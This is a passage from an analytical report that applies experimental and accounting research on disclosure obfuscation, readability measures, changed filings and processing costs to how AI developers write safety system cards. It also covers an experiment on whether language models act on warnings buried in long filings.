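A writer can also hide a result by reporting it as a range. A college ranked tenth may call itself a "top 10" college, which is true but makes readers think it ranks higher. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, tested this on 158 people in Munich, each of whom played 15 rounds as either a writer or a reader. Writers reported on a secret number from 0 to 5. One group could report any range that included the number, while the other could report only the exact number. Writers in both groups could also stay silent.

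Writers given the choice of ranges behaved much as the theory predicts. A writer with a 2 typically reported "2 to 5". Readers should have taken that to mean 2, since a writer with a 3 would have reported "3 to 5". Many did, but many others guessed the middle of the range. Deversi and colleagues counted a reader as naive if they guessed the middle in at least 15 percent of the rounds where the writer had not given an exact number. By that standard 43 percent were naive, more than three times the share in the adding-up experiment. The two experiments measured naivety so differently that neither figure is a good estimate of how many readers of real documents are naive.

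Writers revealed something in only 52 percent of rounds when they had to be exact, compared with 75 percent when they could use ranges. Naive readers still made smaller mistakes under the exact rule, but the improvement across all readers was not statistically significant. It was significant in the 70 percent of rounds in which the writer followed the best strategy, though the economists chose that test after seeing the data.

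Current AI laws allow a great deal of vagueness. In California and New York, a developer's summary of its risk assessments could report only that a model scored below its threshold for the most serious risk, which gives readers an upper limit but not the score. A rule requiring exact scores would probably work better there than it did in Munich, where participants stayed silent more often when they had to be precise. A developer that must summarise its results can't stay silent about them.

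Real documents also cover many results at once, and readers may not become suspicious when a report shows one figure but omits another. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) compared writers who had one secret number from 1 to 5 with writers who had two and could reveal both, either or neither. Writers with two numbers revealed their 1s and 2s 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for writers with one. Those with two revealed more because they expected a half-empty report to make readers suspicious. But readers guessed close to 3, the average, for a hidden number in both versions.

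Expecting scrutiny was enough to make writers more open, which is mildly encouraging for disclosure laws. The effect may not last, though, because companies that publish every few months have time to learn that nobody is checking. Readers who don't wonder about a missing number are also unlikely to notice when a developer leaves out a test it ran on its previous model.

### Writing up bad results

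Accounting researchers have run experiments that are closer to reading real reports than adding up numbers is. Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018), in *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*, examined how managers describe good and bad company results. Reports of bad news were harder to read than reports of good news, but only when the managers had a stronger motive to make themselves look good. Most of the gap came from managers taking more care to write good news clearly, and much less of it came from deliberately obscuring bad news.

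A system card might therefore be clear about a model's strengths and obscure about its risks only because someone edited the opening chapters more carefully. The effect on readers would be much the same if the obscurity were deliberate, so a regulator who cares about what readers learn could require the section on risks to be as clear as the section on abilities without having to establish intent.

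Asay and colleagues also found writing habits that outsiders could look for. Managers describing poor performance wrote more about the future, offered more explanations for the results, and used more passive verbs and fewer words such as "we". All of these have honest uses too, since a developer that finds a problem ought to explain it and say what it will do next.

Clear writing also changes how readers react. Rennekamp (2012), in *Processing Fluency and Investors’ Reactions to Disclosure Readability*, gave small investors more and less readable versions of company news. The more readable versions led to larger changes in their valuations, upwards for good news and downwards for bad. The reason appears to be that readers trust text more when it is easy to read, without realising it. Readers might therefore also trust a well-written summary of weak safety tests more than they should.

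Obscure writing may also hurt the company that publishes it. The University of Iowa's *Study finds clearly written financial statements are good for both investors and managers* describes an experiment in which Asay and fellow researchers showed 203 stock traders the results of an invented chain of sports shops, in either a clear version with bullet points and tables or a harder one. Asay argues that investors who can't follow a company's own account turn to analysts and the business press, and the company loses the chance to explain itself. If an AI developer publishes a system card that is hard to follow, most people may likewise learn about its model from a critic's summary. This prospect would deter developers only if critics read the card and the public reads their summaries.

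### From sums to system cards

No participant in these experiments read a system card. The experiments are good evidence about motive, because the only reason to send 20 numbers instead of one was to confuse the reader, and most people with bad news did so for small amounts of money. They are weaker evidence about how much harm complexity does outside the laboratory, where conditions differ in ways that could make the harm larger or smaller.

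Some suggest that complexity would do more harm in AI documents than in these experiments. A sum has one right answer that anyone can check with enough time. A system card contains hundreds of results whose meaning specialists dispute, so a reader who misunderstands one may never find out. Earlier psychological research has found that people overestimate their performance more when a task is harder. If that applies to reading, readers of a 319-page document may be especially likely to overestimate how well they understood it. A developer also has far more money at stake than a student in an experiment and can afford professional writers and lawyers.

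Other differences suggest that complexity would do less harm in AI disclosures. The players were anonymous and rarely met the same partner twice in a row, so a writer lost nothing by annoying a reader. Developers publish under their own names, to an audience that includes some of the same researchers each time. The typical reader of a system card is also more expert than an undergraduate with a minute to read a report, though experts can be overconfident too.

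The experiments' most important omission is probably communication between readers, who all worked alone. The median guess was right for every secret number, so a few readers who compared answers would usually have found the truth, however long the report. Outside the laboratory, one biologist who understands the table on page 240 can explain it to everyone else. This is a strong reason to expect complexity to do less damage when many capable people read and discuss a document. Discussion helps little if hardly anyone opens the document, and it fails when readers share a blind spot, such as not knowing that the developer dropped a test.

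AI systems complicate the comparison further. A chatbot with a calculator could do the 20-number sum at once, and if readers had used one, the writers in *Complex Disclosure* would have gained nothing from length. It could also spare readers much of the bulk of a real system card. It could not recover the exact figure behind "2 to 5", although it might point out that writers who give that range usually have a 2. Readers might not ask for this help, however. Jin, Luca and Martin suggest a further experiment in which readers could pay for a calculator, and they expect that overconfident readers would undervalue it.

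## Length and readability in company filings

A 10-K contains both a company's own account of its year and audited figures that show how good the year was, so researchers can check whether companies with worse news write reports that are harder to read, as the students in the laboratory did. They need a measure of reading difficulty that a computer can apply to tens of thousands of documents, and much of the disagreement in this research is about whether they have such a measure.

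### The Fog index

Most of the studies use the Fog index, a formula that Robert Gunning published in 1952:

Fog = 0.4 × (average number of words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

If a text averages 25 words a sentence and 20 percent of its words are long, it scores 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18. The score estimates how many years of schooling someone needs to understand the text on a first reading. On the usual scale, 12 to 14 is ideal and 18 or above is unreadable.

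*Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008) was the first study to apply the Fog index to company reports on a large scale. Earlier studies had rarely covered more than a hundred documents, while Li's 2006 draft covers 55,719 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2004. Li removed the tables and financial statements, because the formula only makes sense for prose, and scored the rest. The average report scored 19.4, which counts as unreadable on that scale, and editorials in the Wall Street Journal averaged 15.2.

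Firms with lower profits wrote reports that were harder to read, but the effect was tiny after Li adjusted for other factors that could make a report difficult. These included the firm's size and age, how much its earnings fluctuated, and whether it had bought another company that year. When profits rose from zero to 11 percent of the firm's assets, roughly the difference between a weak firm and a strong one, the Fog score fell by about 0.05, or one word fewer in every eight sentences. Firms making a loss scored 0.16 higher than firms making a profit. Their reports were also about 20 percent longer. Li calls that difference small too, but it would add more than 4,500 words to a report of median length.

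Li's other main result is stronger. Among profitable firms, those with harder-to-read reports had profits that were less likely to last. About five cents less of each extra dollar of profit carried over into the next year at firms with fairly difficult reports (a Fog score of 20.2) than at firms with fairly readable ones (18.4). That difference is about as large as the effect of accruals, income that a firm records before the cash arrives, which accountants already treated as a warning sign.

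A manager who knows that this year's profit won't last has a reason to be unclear about where it came from. In further support of this explanation, Li found that the link was stronger at firms whose executives held more unexercised stock options, and so had more to lose from a falling share price. But a manager who expects the firm's losses to continue also has a reason to hide this, and Li found almost no sign that managers did so.

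Li also looked for wording that psychologists associate with lying. Liars tend to avoid self-references and words such as "except" and "without". Firms with poor results used more of both, contrary to the theory. Asay and colleagues later saw the opposite for words such as "we" in their experiment. But firms whose profits didn't last wrote more about causes and the future, which matches the experiment.

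Li found no link between hard-to-read reports and share returns over the following four years. If managers were trying to fool investors, they don't seem to have succeeded, and Li calls the benefit to managers a puzzle.

### What the measures pick up

Li's results could arise without companies trying to obscure bad news, since bad news may be harder to explain than good news. Bloomfield (2008) weighed several explanations of this sort in a published discussion of Li's article. Aghamolla and Smith found a U-shaped pattern in which very good news also went with harder-to-read reports, which is another reason not to treat a high difficulty score as a sign of bad news.

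A more basic objection is that the Fog index may not measure difficulty. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald (2014) argue that it doesn't suit business writing, because most of the long words in a 10-K are ones that any investor knows, such as "company", "operations" and "management". The sentence "The company's management sold its operations in France last year" has ten words, three of them long, so it scores 0.4 × (10 + 30) = 16, which counts as difficult. "Our swap's fixed leg resets at par if spreads breach the cap" has twelve words and no long ones, so it scores 4.8, which counts as very easy, although few people outside banking could explain it.

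The index would mismeasure the readability of AI documents in the same way. Words like "evaluation", "capability" and "biological" would raise the score of any safety document, even a clear one, while short words like "logit" and "uplift" would lower it, though most readers would have to look them up.

Sentence length is a more sensible guide to readability, but it is hard to measure accurately in financial documents. Loughran and McDonald therefore propose a much cruder measure, the size of the complete text file that the SEC publishes for each filing. They tested it on more than 66,000 filings, according to Quartz's *The fatter a company's annual report, the shakier its stock price*. After larger filings, share prices swung more, analysts disagreed more about future profits, and the companies' next results were further from what analysts expected.

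File size is easy for anyone to check, but it measures more than readability. The complete file includes exhibits, formatting code and pictures, so a company that attaches a 200-page loan agreement has a much larger file without having made its own account any harder to read. File size also depends on the business. A firm with subsidiaries in forty countries has more to report, and its profits would be hard to forecast however briefly it wrote. Loughran and McDonald adjusted for differences like these and don't think they explain the result, but no adjustment is likely to capture them fully. They have since moved towards measuring complexity directly. *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), their review of the field, recommends complexity as a better target than readability, and *Measuring Firm Complexity* (2023) covers how to measure it in the firm itself.

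Loughran and McDonald don't expect file size to work as a readability measure for other kinds of document, such as press releases. It would be a poor measure for a system card, where a few detailed charts can take up more disk space than a hundred pages of text. The Fog score and file size also ignore the order of the material. If a developer moved its worst test result from page 2 to page 240, both would stay the same.

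### Firms with more reason to hide

*Earnings management and annual report readability* (Lo, Ramos and Rogo, 2017) studied firms with an unusually strong motive to make their reports hard to read. These firms had probably managed their earnings to beat the previous year's figure, meaning they had used the discretion in accounting rules to raise their reported profit. The section of their 10-Ks in which managers discuss the results in their own words scored as harder to read than the same section in other firms' filings.

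The finding matters because these firms had good news to report. If only bad news were hard to write about, their discussions should have been easy to read. But outsiders have to infer earnings management, partly from suspiciously small improvements, and some firms honestly do slightly better than the year before. The transactions a firm uses to lift its profit may also take more explaining, whether or not anyone wants to hide them.

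Index funds allow a much cleaner comparison. Funds that track the S&P 500 all hold shares in the same large American companies, so they earn nearly the same return before fees and have nearly the same things to explain, but their fees vary widely. *Obfuscation in Mutual Funds* (deHaan, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two funds in 2019. On an investment of $10,000, Schwab's fund cost $2 in the first year and Deutsche's cost up to $506. Schwab described its fund's aim in 14 words and Deutsche used 60. Schwab's prospectus, the document that tells investors about the fund, averaged 24 words a sentence, while Deutsche's averaged 32.

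The researchers compared 38 of these funds between 1994 and 2017. They measured four things instead of the Fog index: prospectus length, sentence length, the number of funds each prospectus covered, and how much of its summary repeated later text word for word. Xie (2021), one of the study's four authors, reports in a summary of it that expensive funds did worse on all four. Expensive funds also tended to have more share classes and more kinds of fee, which take up space in a prospectus. But the pattern held when the researchers looked only at the statement of the fund's aim and the description of the risks of owning shares, which should read much the same for every fund.

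Xie adds that when the SEC introduced rules for simpler prospectuses in 2009, the funds with the most complex documents simplified them the most. This suggests that some of the complexity was unnecessary, although the most extreme documents in any group tend to move towards the average anyway.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of 38 nearly identical products. The closest might be a published test that several developers run on their models. If two models get similar scores, but one developer explains its result in a paragraph and the other takes six pages, the difference in length can't be due to the test itself.

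### Why filings have grown

10-Ks have probably become so long mainly because regulators kept asking for more. Their median length more than doubled in about a decade, according to *The information content of 10‐K file size change*, which takes the figure from Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence. Their 2017 study used software to sort the text of 10-Ks from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. They trace most of the growth to new requirements from the SEC and the board that sets American accounting standards. Three topics account for nearly all of the growth: the fair value of assets, internal controls and risk factors.

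So documents can double in length without anyone trying to hide anything. Under the new rules, 10-Ks also became more repetitive, less specific and fuller of boilerplate, largely because of the same three topics. Companies still decide what goes in a risk section that a regulator requires.

To show that AI developers are diluting their safety documents by making them longer, a researcher would first have to subtract the pages added because of new laws and new tests. That is harder than it was for 10-Ks because the laws are so recent and developers choose many of their own tests.

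Managers sometimes also try to make up for a difficult filing. Wayne Guay, Delphine Samuels and Daniel Taylor found in 2016 that firms with complex financial statements tend to publish more information voluntarily, such as forecasts of their own earnings. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms use complexity to confuse people. But the researchers also found that the tendency was weaker at firms that were doing badly or seemed to be managing their earnings, whose managers had more reason to hide information.

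### Using analysts as a yardstick

All these studies have trouble separating hard language from a complicated subject, a weakness that the review *The Fog Index in Accounting Research Contributions and Challenges* also identifies. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, found a clever way to attempt it. Every quarter, most large companies hold a conference call in which managers present the results and then take questions from financial analysts. The analysts are talking about the same company on the same day, and they want information, so they have little reason to be obscure. Their language therefore gives a rough idea of how complicated the conversation needs to be. The method has four steps:

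1. Compute the Fog score of the managers' words and, separately, the score of the analysts' questions.
2. Across all the calls, estimate how the managers' score rises and falls with the analysts' score and with signs of a complicated business, such as its size, debts, acquisitions and research spending.
3. Use those estimates to predict the managers' score on each call. The prediction is the informative part of the complexity.
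4. Subtract the prediction from the managers' actual score. What remains is the obfuscating part.

If the method predicts a score of 16 and the managers' presentation scores 19, the obfuscating part is 3. If the presentation scores 14, the obfuscating part is −2, so the managers spoke more plainly than the subject seemed to require. Bushee and Huang's *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, which applies the method to later calls, gives an average prediction of about 16 for presentations and a standard deviation of about 1.5 for the obfuscating part, so a value of 3 would be unusual.

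Bushee and colleagues then checked whether the informative and obfuscating parts of the Fog score behaved differently. They measured how easily investors could trade a company's shares without moving the price, because trading gets harder when some investors seem to know more than others. Using the whole Fog score, harder presentations went with a bigger information gap between investors, but harder answers to questions went with a smaller one. After the split, the informative part went with a smaller gap and the obfuscating part with a bigger one in both halves of the call. These results disappeared, as they should, when the researchers substituted random days or the words of another company's managers.

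According to Arnold's (2018) summary, the study covered 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011 and linked obfuscation to a fall of up to 12 percent in how easily shares traded. Even at struggling firms, the complexity was generally part obfuscation and part useful information. A raw Fog score mixes the two, which may be one reason the effects in Li's study were so small.

The method's weakness is that it labels the remainder "obfuscating". The remainder contains everything the prediction missed, including a manager's natural way of talking, a lawyer's edits and any business complication the researchers didn't measure. Such a complication could widen the gap between investors even if no one obscured anything.

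Bushee and Huang studied almost 30,000 calls from 2006 to 2016 and found that profits grew less in the year after a call with more obfuscation, and more after a call with more informative complexity. They compared each firm with itself over time, so the result can't be due to some companies being habitually long-winded. The link was stronger when there were signs that the firm might have managed its earnings. Managers usually have some idea of how the next year will go, so these findings are what one would expect if they spoke less clearly when they saw trouble coming.

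This method could transfer to AI better than the others. If an outside evaluator has tested the same model, the evaluator's report could take the place of the analysts' questions. If the developer's account were much harder to follow than the evaluator's, something other than the difficulty of the subject would have to explain the gap. The comparison works only if evaluators write their reports without the developer's editing. With so few models to compare, people would probably have to read the two accounts side by side instead of running a regression.

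### What companies say about AI risk

The SEC requires companies to list their most significant risks in the 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4 percent in reports for 2020 to 43 percent in reports for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of them may have copied the warning because other companies had one, but a firm that doesn't use AI can still reasonably worry about competitors or criminals who do.

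To learn what the warnings covered, the researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies. Most were about legal and competitive risks, such as the cost of complying with new regulations or the danger of falling behind. The researchers found boilerplate in every group of companies. Meta, for example, told investors there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", which would be true of any company. The largest technology firms tended to describe harm to society as something other people might cause by misusing AI, and seldom as something their own systems might cause. A few companies were more specific. An investment fund run by Blackstone admitted that neither its manager nor the businesses it owns could fully check how AI tools reach their results.

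Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that they didn't measure boilerplate systematically, so the finding is based on their judgement of a small sample. A stricter test would be to count how many of a company's sentences appear almost unchanged in other companies' filings.

A wider study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, including every company's annual report, for mentions of 24 AI risks. It counted any statement that recognised a risk, however vague, yet 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none. The risks that companies mentioned most were not the ones that a panel of 272 experts considered most severe, and the correlation between mentions and severity (−0.16) was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only four of the 100 largest companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, which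 are central to the new AI laws. Of the 13 that build general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged that AI could discriminate, but only two acknowledged that it could act against the goals of its designers or users.

These figures need careful handling because leaving out a risk is omission rather than dilution, and a company may be managing a risk that it doesn't mention in public. Unlike SB 53, the 10-K requires companies to disclose only risks to themselves and their investors, so they have little reason to discuss harm to others. The sample includes only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

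### From correlation to intent

Even if the whole difference in readability that Li found between loss-making and profitable firms was deliberate, readers could infer very little from it about any one company. The difference is 0.16 points, while individual reports typically differ from the average by about 1.4. If the scores follow a bell curve and someone picks one report from each group at random, the loss-making firm's report will be harder to read about 53 times in 100. A researcher needs roughly 1,200 reports from each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. AI developers publish far fewer system cards than that, and a single difficult one is very weak evidence that its developer has something to hide.

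Better study designs can rule out some innocent explanations. Index funds' documents cover the same subject, so the subject can't explain why they differ. Li's finding about stock options suggests that motive plays a part, though executives with many options may also run more complicated companies. Another possible motive is fear of lawsuits, since a firm that expects trouble may write defensively. Li doubts that this matters much for the 10-K results, because they come mostly from profitable firms, more than 90 percent of which were still profitable a year later. Fear of lawsuits could matter more for AI developers, given the new ban on misleading statements.

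Even the index-fund study can't show that anyone meant to confuse investors. deHaan and colleagues note that a profitable practice can spread without anyone understanding why it works. For example, a fund with a confusing prospectus keeps customers who might otherwise have noticed the fee, and other funds copy it because it does well. They think this possibility strengthens the case for regulation, because managers who don't realise that their documents confuse readers won't fix them unprompted.

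Proof of intent would have to come from inside a company, for instance from an early draft with the worrying result on page 3 and an email asking someone to move it. Researchers who work from published filings never see such evidence, but an attorney general who sued a developer might obtain it.

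## What complexity costs the readers of filings

A hard-to-read filing burdens its readers even if outsiders never learn why it was written that way. Researchers can measure this burden more directly than they can measure intent, because prices and trading records show how quickly investors used a disclosure and sometimes who used it.

*Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) reviews this research and names the three kinds of processing cost.

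| Cost | In a company filing | In a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: learning that a disclosure exists | An investor doesn't know that 10-Ks report important events from after the end of the financial year | A customer doesn't know that developers sometimes report how a model behaved when it seemed to notice a test |
| Acquisition: getting it out of the document | Finding a figure in a footnote, or judging the tone of the managers' discussion | Reading a score off a bar chart that doesn't print the numbers |
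| Integration: working out what it means for a decision | Estimating what a legal settlement does to the value of the shares | Deciding whether a model that outscores virologists on a written test would help someone make a virus |

Putting a document in an obvious place makes it easier to notice and obtain but, as Blankespoor and colleagues point out, does little to lower the cost of integration. California's "clear and conspicuous" rule therefore mainly lowers the costs of noticing and obtaining disclosures.

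Because reading takes time and money, a filing that anyone can download isn't public information in the sense economists usually mean. If share prices already reflected everything in every filing, nobody could earn back the cost of reading one, so people would stop reading, and prices would stop reflecting the filings. Prices therefore have to lag far enough behind the filings for careful readers to make money. A researcher who finds an alarming result on page 240 of a system card can publish it but can rarely profit from it, so such a result could stay unnoticed for much longer than a similar fact in a 10-K.

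Time spent reading one document also can't be spent on another. Blankespoor and colleagues describe evidence that investors respond less fully to a company's results when many other companies report on the same day, and that analysts make worse forecasts in the afternoon, as they tire.

### A year's edits that investors missed

In February 2010 Baxter International, an American maker of medical products, filed its 10-K for 2009. In the previous year's report, Baxter had warned of possible "additional charges" over its Colleague pump, which delivers fluids and drugs to patients. This time it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and mentioned the pump almost three times as often. The share price didn't react. Two months later the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling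 the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20 percent in about two weeks.

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, use this example to introduce a test of whether investors generally miss such changes. They collected about 345,000 annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed between 1995 and 2014, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They compared each report with the one the same company had filed for the same period a year earlier.
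2. They scored how similar the two texts were. One of their four measures divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words out of six, so they score 0.83. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect weakness in sales" share two out of eight and score 0.25. The other measures count how often each word appears, or how many edits would turn one text into the other.
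3. Each month they sorted companies into five equal groups, from those that had changed their reports most to those that had changed them least.
4. They calculated the return from buying shares in the group that had changed least and betting against the group that had changed most, holding each position for three months.

The strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percent a month, depending on the measure, or up to 7 percent a year. Prices hardly moved in the days around the filing. The gap in returns opened gradually over the next six months, kept growing for up to 18 months and didn't reverse, so investors hadn't just overreacted. Companies that changed their reports more later had lower profits and were more likely to go bankrupt.

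The direction of the effect reflects the tone of the changes, 86 percent of which were negative. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out, which gives lawyers a reason to add it. The minority of positive changes predicted higher returns.

Changes to the risk factors section mattered most, with returns of up to 1.88 percent a month. That widely quoted figure is the highest among several sections and measures, and Cohen and colleagues call the comparison between sections suggestive.

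Analysts who follow these companies also missed the changes. Companies that had rewritten their reports later announced profits below analysts' forecasts. Analysts know when a 10-K is due, so they apparently either didn't compare it with the last one or didn't see what the differences implied. The tables in a 10-K usually show last year's figures beside this year's, but comparing the text requires opening both reports.

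Cohen and colleagues tested the inattention explanation in two ways. They used the SEC's download records to work out how many of a report's readers had also downloaded the previous year's. Where more had done so, prices reacted more at the time of filing and drifted less afterwards, although the smaller drift was statistically significant for only two of the four similarity measures. They also separated out the roughly one third of reports that made explicit comparisons, with phrases such as "compared to last year", and found that the delayed returns came mainly from the rest. A few words pointing to the change seem to have been enough for investors to notice it.

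These tests don't prove that investors overlooked the changes, since companies whose readers download two years of reports may differ in other ways. But the main alternative explanations look weaker. The companies whose reports changed most were on average larger than those whose reports changed least, and they were cheap to bet against, so trading costs don't explain why investors didn't take the profit.

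Li found that hard-to-read 10-Ks didn't predict share returns over the next four years, but *Lazy Prices* shows that changed 10-Ks did. Investors may allow for a company that always writes badly but have more trouble with a sentence that has become slightly worse since last year. If the same holds for AI disclosures, changes to a safety framework, or differences between a new system card and the last one, may be easier to miss than anything a readability score would pick up.

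The similarity scores measure changes in wording, not meaning, so changing "will" to "may" in a promise to delay a dangerous model would hardly move any of them. In finance, the missed information eventually reached everyone through recalls, lawsuits or poor profits, which is how Cohen and colleagues could tell that it mattered. An AI developer's weakened promise, however, might have no visible consequence for years.

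### Small readers and large ones

Suppose that reading a filing properly takes $200 worth of someone's time and shows that a stock is overpriced by 1 percent. An investor with $5,000 in the stock would save $50, so reading the filing wouldn't be worth the time. A fund with $50 million in the stock would save $500,000. Even if both understood the filing equally well, the small investor would be the first to stop reading as filings became more complex.

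In one of the trading studies that Blankespoor and colleagues review, Miller (2010) found that complicated filings deter small traders more than large ones, and that small traders also disagree more about what a complicated filing means. Other researchers found that only small traders responded to "pro forma" earnings, a profit figure that managers calculate by their own rules, and that only the largest traders took accruals (income recorded before the cash arrives) into account. If readers of system cards behave the same way, those with the least time will rely most on the developer's own headline summary.

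Giving small investors information doesn't always help. In *Why Do Individual Investors Disregard Accounting Information?*, Blankespoor, deHaan and colleagues (2019) studied individual investors who had the latest earnings news in front of them. Many ignored it and traded on recent price movements instead. Learning of the news and obtaining it took almost no effort, so the remaining obstacle was probably integrating it into their trading decisions.

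Large investors do better but still leave much of the information unused. In one study, mutual funds and pension funds tended to trade against earnings surprises, even though prices in the same sample kept drifting in the direction of the surprise. Blankespoor and colleagues list several possible reasons. Extra reading may cost more than it earns, though they note that there is little direct evidence for this. Fund managers may also care more about this quarter's performance than about long-run value, or they may be overconfident.

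Much of the research identifies small investors by the size of their trades. That method stopped working well in the 2000s, when large investors began splitting their orders into small pieces. But the broad pattern also appears in data from brokerage accounts, where researchers know who the customer is.

Small readers of AI disclosures have less protection than small investors. Someone who can't follow 10-Ks can buy an index fund and pay prices that more careful investors have helped to set. A hospital choosing a chatbot has no price that reflects specialists' views of the chatbot's safety. A government with its own testing institute can assign staff to analyze a system card, but the hospital has to find an intermediary or go without that analysis.

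### When reading gets cheaper

An ideal test of processing costs would lower them for readers of some companies' disclosures without changing the disclosures. The Associated Press (AP) created nearly these conditions in October 2014, when it began using software to write short articles about companies' quarterly results. Simmons (2017), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a study of the change by Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu.

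The AP went from covering about 400 companies a quarter to more than 4,000 because the software was cheap, so the new coverage didn't depend on whether a company had done anything newsworthy. The articles appeared a few hours after each company's press release and contained only information that was already public. A typical one gave the profit or loss, whether it beat or missed analysts' forecasts, and how the shares had done that year.

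The study covered 2,433 companies that the AP hadn't written about before, with a median market value of $250 million. After the AP began publishing articles about them, trading in the two days around an earnings announcement rose by 11 percent on average. It also became easier to buy or sell the shares without moving the price. Short articles repeating old news were enough to bring in people who hadn't been paying attention, most likely individual investors.

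But the study found no evidence that prices reflected the news any faster. More people took part, but that doesn't mean more people understood the results, and the professionals who set prices already had the figures. The articles also depended on companies reporting a simple, comparable number, profit per share, that software could compare with a forecast. Most tests in a system card have no agreed number or forecast, so software that filled in a template would have little to report.

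In a 2012 study that Blankespoor and colleagues discuss, Kelly and Ljungqvist found that investors responded less well to a company's disclosures after an intermediary unexpectedly reduced its coverage of that company. Few people read AI safety documents for a living, so losing one newsletter or research group that covers them could have a similar effect.

### Machines that read filings

Automated downloads of 10-Ks and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Downloading reports doesn't require comparing them, and the profits reported in *Lazy Prices* were spread fairly evenly over 1995 to 2014, so this growth didn't obviously make investors better at spotting changed wording in those years.

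*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, by Cao and three co-authors, found that firms with more machine readers prepared filings that were easier for software to process and used fewer words that algorithms score as negative. Two events support the link. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, which showed companies which words to avoid, and in 2018 BERT, an early AI language model, gave them a second kind of machine reader to consider. Firms adjusted their filings more if they needed to raise money or faced less risk of lawsuits.

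A program with "loss" on its list of negative words marks down "we made a loss in Europe" but may miss "European results came in under plan", though an investor would read both as much the same news. Modern AI models are harder to fool, but their judgements also follow patterns, and a company can test its draft on the same models its readers use.

### A withdrawn measure of padding

Dilution by volume would be much easier to study if AI could measure how much of a document is padding. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev reported in *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) that it could, but they withdrew the paper in October 2025 after one of them tried to replicate its key results independently and the new analyses didn't support the findings. The original results still circulate.

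They had asked ChatGPT to summarise managers' discussions of results and transcripts of earnings calls. Chicago Booth's *The Equation* described "bloat" as the difference in length between the original and the best summary, which kept relevant words and dropped redundant ones. Reported bloat was about 70 percent. The paper also linked bloat to less efficient share prices, and Chicago Booth's *ChatGPT Could Help Investors Make More Informed Decisions* added that it was generally higher when a company reported losses in a negative tone. These findings should no longer serve as evidence. *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024) reported that GPT-4 predicted the direction of company earnings better than analysts did, but it cannot support the case for AI readers either, because Nikolaev withdrew its latest version from the same online archive in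 February 2025.

Even a replicable version of the bloat measure would have trouble with system cards, because a summary can be much shorter than a document even when the rest isn't padding. The details of how a developer ran a test are the first thing a summary drops, but a specialist needs them to judge whether the result means anything.

### Finding a fact and using it

*Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a preliminary draft from August, tests whether an AI model that can find a warning in a long filing also takes it into account. For each of twelve American companies, Liu and Liu wrote a paragraph describing a specific risk, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They placed it in a condensed version of the company's filing and asked the model for a judgement about the company. They then replaced the paragraph with neutral ones of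 the same length and measured the warning's influence as the difference between the judgements.

Next they surrounded the filing with increasing amounts of unrelated accounting and legal prose, up to 128,000 tokens (roughly 100,000 words). The table shows the warning's influence in percentage points for two models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Length of text in tokens | Small model: probability of recommending a sale | Larger commercial model: estimated chance of default within a year |
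|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +3.2 | +6.06 |
| 8,000 | +0.5 | +3.79 |
| 32,000 | +0.1 | +4.59 |
| 128,000 | +0.4 | +3.15 |

At 32,000 tokens and above, the warning affected the small model no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. Yet when Liu and Liu asked the model directly about the risk in a separate conversation, it found the right facts for all twelve companies, even at 128,000 tokens. The larger model kept about half of its response to the warning, but at full length this could not be distinguished from the effect of inserting irrelevant text. Results were similar for real warnings in twenty complete 10-Ks. The model correctly answered questions about every warning, but deleting the warning from the full filing made almost no difference to its judgement.

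Of the three costs, AI had nearly eliminated acquisition but left integration high. The direct questions did not test awareness, because they named the risk and so tested whether a model can find something the reader already knows to ask about.

Letting the model reason for longer didn't restore the warning's influence. Splitting the filing into chunks and summarising each one removed the influence even in the shortest text, because the summaries left the warning out. Anyone who judges a system card from an AI summary may miss warnings in the same way. The warning's influence at 128,000 tokens rose to 8.5 points when the key facts about the risk were restated in a structured form just before the model gave its judgement, with the full filing still available.

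The experiment didn't include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but the trend across the models it did include is encouraging. The largest freely downloadable model responded about as strongly at 128,000 tokens as the small one did at 2,000. Today's best models may well cope with a 10-K. Whether they can cope with a 319-page system card would need checking, since at 400 words a page it would come to about 170,000 tokens, many of them in tables.

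### Does cheap reading defeat dilution?

Software can search a long card in minutes, which weakens dilution by volume. AI readers should be especially good at comparing successive versions of a document, a comparison that investors neglected in *Lazy Prices*. One of the paper's four measures used only the Track Changes function in Microsoft Word, so an unannounced revision of a safety framework is easy to find once somebody thinks to look.

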